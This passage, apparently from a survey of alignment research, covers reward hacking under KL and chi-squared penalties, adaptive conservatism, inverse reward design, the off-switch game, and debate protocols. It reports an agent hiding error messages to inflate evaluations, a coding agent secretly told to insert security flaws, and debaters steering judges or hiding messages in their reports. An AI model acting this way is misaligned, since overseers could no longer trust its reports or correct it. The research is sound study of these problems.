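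Suppose the reward model overscores one kind of worthless report by s points. Training makes such reports just common enough to raise the average score by ten points, and changes nothing else. The starting model wrote them with probability 1/s³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^−s in the light-tailed case.

| Points of error, s | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model writes it | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
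| KL cost in nats, heavy tail | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| KL cost in nats, light tail | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL divergence needed to gain the ten points shrinks towards zero as the error grows, so even a very strict KL limit allows the gain. Readers do not benefit, because the other reports are no better than before. In the light-tailed case, the same gain always requires about 10 nats, so real improvements can compete with error as a way to raise the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

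They also provide some evidence for the defence. They sampled scores from two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for text with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best find 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A developer can also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. A cap causes harm only where extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading system.

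The assumption that errors are independent of true value is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues suspect it fails in practice, because Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. In one of their examples, scores are noisy for mediocre reports but exact for very good and very bad ones, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extreme scores still picks lucky mediocre reports, because extreme scores come from luck more often than from excellence.

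Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, object that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between score and intention, developers cannot distinguish a harmless gap from one that leads to collapse. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, which is a call for more restraint. Defenders of the view can reply that Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. But Gao and colleagues had the true scores to fit the curve to, whereas for the vaccine report somebody would first have to supply reliable verdicts.

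### Staying where the proxy was good

Designers usually choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and finding something that tracks their aim there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy could be ordinary human driving, or a language model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an r-correlated proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

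In their traffic simulation, the true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars drive as people do. But a policy that optimises speed makes the self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so the correlation in human driving gives no information about what happens when cars do.

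Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. They measure this with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each situation the new policy visits, one takes the ratio of its visits to the base policy's, and χ² is the average ratio minus one. With each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

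If r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy has risen by 0.4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125. If r is 0.5, the bound is slightly negative and does not guarantee any improvement. The bound can therefore guarantee that the true reward has risen, but it requires knowing r, much as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires knowing an angle. The matching penalty is √χ² times √(1 − r²), in the same units, so a weaker proxy calls for more restraint.

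Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider that worst-case guarantee weak. They calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and train the policy to perform as well as possible under it. In the r = 0.8 example, their bound gives a true gain of at least 0.14 instead of 0.125.

The χ² penalty also deals with the flawed report in the table above. With a heavy tail and an error of 1,000 points, the change in policy has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in any single action, yet it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy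 range.

In that simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599.0, and the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. The χ² penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The improvement was smaller for a language model, whose true score was 16.4 at the start, 9.2 without a penalty, 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the χ² penalty. However, the results with penalties are for whichever penalty weight gave the best true reward, and a developer who lacks the true reward cannot choose the weight that way.

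The theorem does not apply if the new policy reaches situations that the base policy never visits, because, as Liu and colleagues note, the correlation does not constrain the true reward there. Someone also has to estimate r by judging a sample of the base policy's outputs. This is easier than judging an optimised system, since the outputs are ordinary reports and a few experts could spend weeks on them. But if the experts are swayed by confident prose, as the readers are, they will overestimate r, because they will be measuring how well the score agrees with their own verdicts rather than with the true reward.

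### Caution that adjusts to recorded losses

All the methods so far require someone to choose the amount of caution beforehand. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust it while the system works. At each step, the system considers several actions, including a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Weaker models act as overseers and score every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest utility − λΔ, where λ sets the amount of caution. Someone then records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the loss rate people will tolerate and η is a step size.

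With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and every clean step lowers it by 0.005. The two balance at one loss in twenty. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that holds error rates near a target without assumptions about how the data arise. After T actions, the method guarantees that

average recorded loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/T

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 2, the average after 1,000 actions is at most 7.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. In its basic form it needs a recorded loss after every action, a baseline that never causes a loss, and overseers whose scores for every other action differ at least somewhat from their scores for the baseline. The overseers need not be good. If they are poor, the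 system retreats to the baseline more often and does less useful work.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software problems, using a coding agent that they had secretly instructed to insert a security flaw about half the time. Without oversight, 55% of the accepted solutions contained such a flaw and 29% passed the tests. With a target flaw rate of 5%, 5.0% contained a flaw, but only 14.3% passed. Always choosing the safe baseline would have solved 12%. In a text adventure game with a target violation rate of 15%, the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the game reward stayed about the same.

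The guarantee covers only the average of the recorded losses. It does not limit the harm from any single action, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Random errors in the records do little damage because they average out, but systematic errors do not. If reviewers miss half of all losses, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. In the software test, the researchers knew which solutions contained a flaw. But judging the whole vaccine report would bring back the original difficulty, so a developer would do better to record something narrower that a reviewer can check, such as invented citations.

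### How much an unrestrained score would have to contain

Restraint gives up some of what a capable system could achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this sacrifice is unavoidable whenever designers fix the score for outcomes in advance. They model a system that understands its environment and brings about whatever outcome scores highest, and ask how much information about the designers' preferences the score must contain for the result to be acceptable. In a complex world, any particular outcome is usually out of reach, so the score must rank a vast number of alternatives correctly.

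Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, optimising an arbitrary score gives about 0.01, and no single outcome can be reached with a probability above one in a million. A theorem by Marklund and colleagues then requires at least 2.3 million bits of information. A reader who compares two reports supplies at most one bit. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far from true of people's preferences. A second version allows preferences to be identical within known groups of outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is still prohibitive.

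They also prove a result in favour of restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits are available, some score of that size, optimised to some level, beats the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designers' preferences. The result assumes that some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows that such a score and level exist, but it does not identify the right level or show that a developer's actual score would work. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the score as the system operates, using people's feedback and the system's own questions, which means the system cannot treat its current score as final.

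### Treating the score as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The system assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it would produce good behaviour in those situations:

P(chosen reward, given the true objective) ∝ e^(k × true value of the resulting behaviour in the design situations)

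where k reflects how carefully the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then turns the chosen reward into a probability for each possible true objective.

Suppose a designer writes a scoring rule for reports on established vaccines, where every useful study is public. The rule gives no weight to unpublished data from manufacturers, because the question never came up. For a new vaccine, such data may be most of what exists, and a system that takes the rule literally will use it freely. Under inverse reward design, the designer would have written the same rule whether the true weight on manufacturers' data was −5, 0 or +5, so the rule is no evidence about which is right. If the three are equally likely, using the data has an average value of zero and a worst case of −5. A cautious system will leave the data out or ask. This behaviour requires aversion to risk as well as doubt, since a system that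 maximised the average would be indifferent. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main experiment, the designer's reward for a robot covered grass and dirt but not lava, and the cautious robot crossed lava much less often than one that took the reward literally.

In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the reward by treating everything the person does as uncertain evidence about it, and the person has a reason to teach. Stuart Russell made this the basis of a general programme for AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he argues that a machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people correct it.

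A small calculation in the style of *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by the same group, shows why. A machine estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine first lets a person veto the action, and that person always knows whether it is good or bad, only good actions go ahead and the average is 6. The machine therefore gains by deferring, even without a reward for obedience.

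The result depends on how often the person is wrong and how uncertain the machine is. If the person is wrong a fraction ε of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10ε, which is less than acting at once when ε is above 0.4. A machine that is 95% sure the action is good does better by deferring only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the machine's confidence is justified, ignoring the person does no harm on average. The danger is a machine that is confident because its list of possible objectives omits the true one. Supporters can reply that designers should keep the list broad and make sure people can switch the machine off whatever it calculates. The second measure is sensible, but it does not rely on the machine's uncertainty.

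Another response to uncertainty about objectives is to train a system to predict accurately and leave users to apply their preferences afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which developers should do this. If a ministry considers a missed outbreak four times as bad as a false alarm, it should act whenever the predicted probability of an outbreak is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it later decides that a missed outbreak is even worse, it can lower the threshold without retraining the system. This works when users can set a sensible threshold, but Gans shows that building preferences into training can be better when users find the probabilities too hard to use.

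### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

A system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour must decide which of their actions were mistakes. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the system cannot determine this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, possibly badly. Many pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same actions.

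An adviser who always picks the more confident of two reports may value confidence and choose well. She may instead value accuracy and wrongly take confidence as a sign of it, or even prefer hesitant reports and choose the opposite of what she wants every time. All three accounts predict every choice she will make, so collecting more of her choices cannot distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal to the ministry, which should favour confident reports if the first account is true and accurate ones if the second is.

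Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of the adviser's behaviour does not help to identify her values, and may favour the wrong answer. A few extra lines turn any description of what she does into the claim that she values doing exactly that and chooses perfectly. The claim that she always chooses the opposite of what she values is about equally short. A realistic account has to describe her values and her errors separately, so it is probably longer than either.

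Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the task requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Defenders of assistance games can accept this, because people constantly make such assumptions about each other. If the adviser learns that the confident report had invented its citations and says she regrets choosing it, most people would conclude that she had wanted accuracy. A designer can build in the rule that considered regret outweighs a first choice. The rule is reasonable, but it only helps when somebody discovers the error and tells the adviser, which won't happen if nobody can check the vaccine report.

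### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even if a designer knows how a person reasons, the person may see too little. Lang and colleagues, including Russell, analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that the evaluator reasons sensibly from what she sees, but that the training process treats her verdicts as if she had seen everything. In one example, an agent installs software and can discard the error messages before the evaluator reads the log.

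The report-writing system could do something similar when it reruns a trial's statistical analysis. Suppose the analysis succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody will repair it. The adviser sees only the log and believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success, so she values it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4.

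| Policy | True average value | Average value in the adviser's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its failures | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hides its failures | 3.6 | 8.4 |

Training on her verdicts therefore teaches the system to hide failures, and her becoming more suspicious does not solve this. If she learns that a clean log now means success only 60% of the time, she values it at 3.6. A system that shows its failures still does worse, at about 0.2, because she cannot tell which clean logs are honest.

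Lang and colleagues call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*, in which the system leads the evaluator to overestimate its work. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the system spends effort proving to the evaluator that its work is good when she would rather it did something more useful. They prove that if the policy the evaluator rates highest is worse than the truly best policy, it must show at least one of these faults relative to the best policy. These faults can arise even when the evaluator reasons correctly, although experiments have also found human raters approving convincing wrong answers.

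Lang and colleagues also examine the remedy of including the evaluator's beliefs in the calculation. Comparisons reveal only gaps between values, so we fix the value of a visible failure at −5. Let a be the value of a success and b the value of a hidden failure. If the developer knows that the adviser reads a clean log as a 90% chance of success, he can infer from her verdicts that 0.9a + 0.1b = 8.4. The true values, a = 10 and b = −6, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 8.4 and b = 8.4, which would reward a hidden failure as highly as a success. The developer cannot tell which solution is correct by collecting more verdicts of the same kind.

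If we also assume that a hidden failure is never better than a visible one, showing failures is at least as good as hiding them, and nobody has to work out a or b. This is the defence's strongest reply, because a modest and plausible assumption can rule out the harmful policy without anyone having to specify the whole objective. But the developer can write this assumption down only if they know that failures can be hidden. To use the adviser's verdicts for anything else, the developer must also know what the adviser assumes about searches and analyses she never sees, which ordinary comparison data don't include.

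## The view that a weak judge can verify strong systems through debate

An adviser who reads a clean log cannot tell whether an error message is missing from it. A second AI system that watched the whole run could tell her, and could show her the command that discarded the message. Debate generalizes this by having two AI systems of roughly equal ability argue in front of a judge who knows less than either, with training that rewards the one that convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks where people cannot evaluate an answer directly. Supporters expect the two systems to find the small disagreement that decides whether the vaccine report is right, and expect the adviser to settle it correctly without understanding the whole report.

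### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Under the basic rules, both systems see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They play a zero-sum game, taking turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit to refute a false story, so a liar must keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. A liar who calls it a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, perhaps as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it.

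If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, so training systems to win should also make them honest. Irving and colleagues regard whether it holds as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. The rules do not assign either system a false answer to defend. A system may answer that the evidence does not settle the question, but it has to defend that answer, since otherwise it could avoid every hard question by claiming not to know.

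### A debate about the vaccine report

Suppose the ministry will buy the vaccine if it prevents at least a third of severe malaria cases. The report recommends buying it based on four equally large trials. It lists the vaccine as preventing 30%, 40%, 30% and 60% of severe cases in those trials, an average of 40%. The writer, the system that produced the report, claims that the vaccine meets the threshold. The critic, a second copy of the same model, denies it.

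The critic could challenge any of the report's 200 citations. It chooses the fourth trial, which it says found 16%, not 60%. The writer agrees that this correction would lower the average to 29%, but replies that 60% is the figure for children who received every dose. The critic answers that the trial's results table gives 16% for those children, and names the page. The two systems now disagree only about one number on that page, so the adviser looks it up in the trial paper and declares a winner.

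The judge has not read the other 199 sources or assessed the statistics, but the debate gives her some evidence about them because the critic had a strong incentive to choose its best objection. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the points at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about the many games they could have played. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument. If the writer had dropped the fourth trial and offered some other reason to buy the vaccine, it would have lost the debate.

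The main effect is on later reports. A writer that expects such a critic does better by reporting 29% from the start, so the prospect of having one number checked gives it a reason to get all of them right. But to prompt that check, the critic had to know which number was wrong.

### What a second debater adds in theory

Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

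| Who takes part | The answer to question q is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | H accepts q | P |
| Judge and one system | some statement x makes H accept | NP |
| Judge and two systems, one statement each | some x makes H accept, for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Judge and two systems, many statements | some x₀ works for every x₁, given some x₂, for every x₃, and so on | PSPACE |

With one system, the judge can handle any question where a "yes" comes with a proof that she can check, such as a completed sudoku, which is much easier to check than to find. An opponent can search for flaws in the proof, and further statements let the debaters search for flaws in the objections. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes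 exponential time. This follows quickly from a known result in complexity theory, that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row. One debater chooses the statements that follow "some", the other chooses those that follow "every", and H checks the result.

Counting primes is a simple case. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If a debater says 78,499, it must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check only about 20 additions and whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

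This works because the opponent knows the correct count for every half. The theorem assumes that both debaters can calculate anything and play optimally, and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They argue that a weak judge need not be what limits a strong system.

A single system can achieve as much as two debaters if the task has an exact mathematical definition. Adi Shamir published a theorem in 1992 showing that a judge can also verify any claim in PSPACE by asking one untrusted prover well-chosen random questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why this does not cover work like the vaccine report. The proof requires the code of the computation, but the report depends on human judgements that people can make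 without being able to write them as code. The theorem fails for computations that consult such a black box, but the judge can verify them if a second prover competes with the first.

The judge in a debate also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect. In their protocol, the writer sets out every step of a computation, and the critic either accepts it or names one step that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the disputed step and three more for its result and two inputs. A computation of a billion steps therefore requires about 33 bits. They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. This result again assumes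 debaters with unlimited computing power, and it does not limit the time the judge needs to reach a decision. If the disputed step is a human judgement, such as whether two trials are comparable, the judge may need an hour to decide something that takes a second to read.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Two methods related to debate also split a hard question into easier ones. In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person divides a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions. For the vaccine report, the adviser might ask what each trial found and whether the trials were comparable. To save human time, developers also train models to imitate how she splits questions and combines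 answers.

Amplification can reach PSPACE too, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that a computer can solve by splitting them repeatedly to a polynomial depth. According to Irving and colleagues, the practical difference is who chooses the subquestions. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of 1,000. In a debate, one system names its choice and the other wins if it can name a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification by comparing pairs needs about ten levels of questions. Debate loses this advantage if the system that asks the subquestions in amplification is also trained to expose errors in the answers, which makes amplification resemble debate.

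*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, divides the evaluation among AI helpers. One might check the report's citations and another its statistics, and the adviser would use their findings to compare two reports. She can train these helpers directly, because their tasks are easier to judge, or use further helpers to judge their work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement, and calls it premature to rank this method against debate for systems in practical use. All these methods depend on somebody judging the pieces correctly, which is doubtful when the subquestions have no answer key.

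### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to counter ambiguous wording, their rules let the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater what a statement meant, and the copy does not know where the debate went afterward. They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both sides know there is an error but neither can locate it.

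They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, to illustrate the problem. In a slightly simplified version, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and the number's square root. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one was false could find the factors by repeatedly splitting the range, and much encryption relies on that being hard. So splitting the range hides this lie, although it exposed the earlier one about how many primes there are.

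Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked just like honest ones. The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, but otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then supports the subclaim with another one chosen the same way, and so on. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten subclaims are all false is about one in a thousand. The debater therefore almost certainly ends up defending something true, and the error lies in one of the steps above it.

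The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, since honest ones are long too. Two of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 steps when less than half of each was worked out. If a judge is 99% confident in each of 30 independent steps, she should be only 74% confident that all of them are right, and only 29% confident if she is 96% confident in each step.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust the outcome of a debate only when random checks would probably find an error. That requires an argument that is short compared with the available computing power, or one that stays correct unless it contains many errors. They believe that many important decisions have neither kind of argument. An expert may know the answer from long experience that can't be reduced to a manageable chain of simple steps. They expect the same problem to limit amplification.

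### Writing the whole argument out

*Doubly-efficient debate*, introduced by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2023, avoids obfuscation by removing the repeated splitting. The writer must set out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest critic checks the steps, using about as much computation as solving the problem would take, and names one that is wrong. The judge then needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one example, a model drafts a long legal contract, and a person needs to read only a fixed number of its sentences to provide the training signal.

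A dishonest writer can no longer rely on a subclaim that nobody has examined, because every step is written out and small enough to check. But the writer has to produce all those steps, which for the vaccine report would mean justifying every decision to include or exclude a study in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. This may be impossible even when the system reached the conclusion quickly, since its reasoning may use concepts that take a very long time to explain to a person.

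The fixed number of judgements can also be large. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol treats each judgement as random and estimates how often people would say yes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version, in which the judge resolves a dispute with 192 × d² × log 100 samples. Here d is 150 × K, and K measures how strongly small changes in the judgements can affect the final answer. If K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so this is not an estimate of how many samples a judge would need in practice, but a number that stays fixed as arguments grow may still be more than a ministry could pay for.

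### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to repeated splitting and changed the critic's task. The *prover*, which makes the claim, divides it into subclaims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and does not have to say which one is false. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins.

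In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each half a probability of 50%. The prover, which built the argument, then has to find the error instead of its opponent. To win, it would have to know which half contains the factor, and it is no better at factoring than the opponent. The estimator's probabilities need not be correct, as long as the prover cannot tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can produce such probabilities with not much more computation than the prover uses. They construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself.

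The change makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose a true claim needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, and the estimator assigns each a probability of 99%. Each probability is only one percentage point too low, but together they are compatible with one of the subclaims always being false. The protocol therefore requires a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the verdict on the main claim. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Chen, Li and Xun, co-authors of the current version, found the mistake and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability.

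Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. If a claim is false, an honest estimator wins on average over many questions, whether or not the argument is stable, but the protocol may still accept some false claims. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's strategy, which makes it harder to find through training.

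### Arguments that survive a few errors

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems. In their protocol, the writer splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the claim depends too heavily on individual subclaims, the critic shows this and the writer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to it. After d such moves, a person judges the last subclaim.

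Suppose a writer claims that most of 90 studies support the vaccine, and says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 support it, so the writer has misreported at least 15 of the 60. A critic who checks one of the 60 at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported study. Li and colleagues write ρ for the inverse of this minimum chance, so here ρ is 4. If the writer had said that 46 studies support the vaccine, a single error would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 46.

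With d levels of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. Checking every subclaim at the bottom would require 90³, or 729,000, judgements. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and the honest strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method limited to human verdicts can do much better. With these values, such a method needs at least 58 judgements to keep its error rate at or below 5%.

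The same result shows where debate stops helping. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 steps, ρ is 100, and two levels of splitting require about 10,000 debates. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise human judgement at each step and fails if one judgement is wrong. That seems right for a literature review, where several studies usually bear on each point, but it is less reassuring for a statistical analysis, where one wrong line of code can reverse the result. The theorems therefore confirm much of what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. Debate works for robust arguments, but it is still unclear how many important decisions can be supported by such arguments.

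These calculations also assume a perfect judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate defines correctness by human judgement, and that in practice every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the adviser wrongly rules against a correct report in 1% of debates, the report passes all 190 only 15% of the time. The ministry could count losses instead of rejecting the report after one. But a correct report would lose about 1% of its debates and a false one perhaps only 2.5%, so telling them apart would take many more debates.

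A second debater may be unnecessary if an argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. They show that a judge can verify a single system's work if the result would stay the same even with a small share of its human judgements wrong. If that share is 5%, a false result requires errors in more than 5% of the judgements, and 60 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. However, their protocol has to fix the structure of the whole computation in advance, while debaters can work out the relevant part of an argument as they go.

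### True statements that still steer the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways that nobody examined. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. Similarly, a system defending a correct conclusion about the vaccine could choose facts that make its manufacturer look good. The critic gains nothing by objecting, because the facts are true and the conclusion is right.

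Holland and colleagues analyse how a debater can pass the judge information unrelated to the question. They use the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgements, where the writer reports a probability at each step. The critic estimates the same probability from samples, so it has to tolerate small differences, and the writer can send a message by shifting all its reports slightly up or down. They prove that small enough shifts barely affect the writer's chance of winning, while the information conveyed grows with the number of rounds until the judge could work out the whole message. As a partial remedy, they let the critic challenge the average difference over recent rounds. Averaging over four times as many rounds detects shifts half as large, but gives the judge more work. The remedy addresses only persistent shifts in one direction, and would not stop a debater from choosing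 flattering facts. The theorem also covers only how much information reaches the judge, and does not show how far that information changes her mind.

### From a verdict to a reward

Developers train systems through debate by turning the judge's verdict into a number v between −1 and 1. The writer receives v as its reward, the critic receives −v, and both learn from these rewards through reinforcement learning. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines this use of debate, with a weaker model supplying the reward for a stronger one.

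How verdicts are converted into rewards affects whether debaters do best by being honest. Suppose one debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the other says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. The overconfident debater then gains 0.02 points over its opponent in 98% of cases and loses 5.3 points in the other 2%, so it does worse on average.

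Since people cannot judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict their verdicts, and comparing it with people on the same debates. They expect the reward model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But winning in front of a reward model is again a specified objective, and enough optimisation may exploit the model's errors, as happened in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. After training, a developer can use the writer's answers without a debate, as Irving and colleagues propose. Alternatively, the developer can keep running debates without people and trust an answer unless the critic finds a flaw, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in their 2023 paper.

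In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier theory leaves out learning. That theory shows that a winning strategy exists when the debaters know how the judge decides, but real debaters have to work this out from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues also expect an advanced AI's main advantage to be knowledge of the world that people have not acquired, rather than raw computation, and conclude that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

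Lechner and colleagues model debaters who propose an answer to each question in a series, argue about it and receive a verdict, but never see the true answer. The measure of success is how few wrong answers they propose. For some problems, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn, while debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make only a fixed number of mistakes. This challenges the adversarial design, although the cooperating debaters already share the goal of answering correctly. Irving and colleagues rejected joint rewards for honesty because developers have no independent definition of honesty, and two systems could agree on a convincing lie.

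A judge's mistakes can also cause a larger number of mistakes by the systems it trains. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. If the learner instead sees the true answers in all but k rounds, its mistake rate eventually approaches the error rate in the data. A judge who errs in 2% of debates might therefore leave the systems wrong several times as often as the judge, however long they train. These are worst cases, and the result does not show that ordinary tasks behave this way.

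### What else a safe system requires

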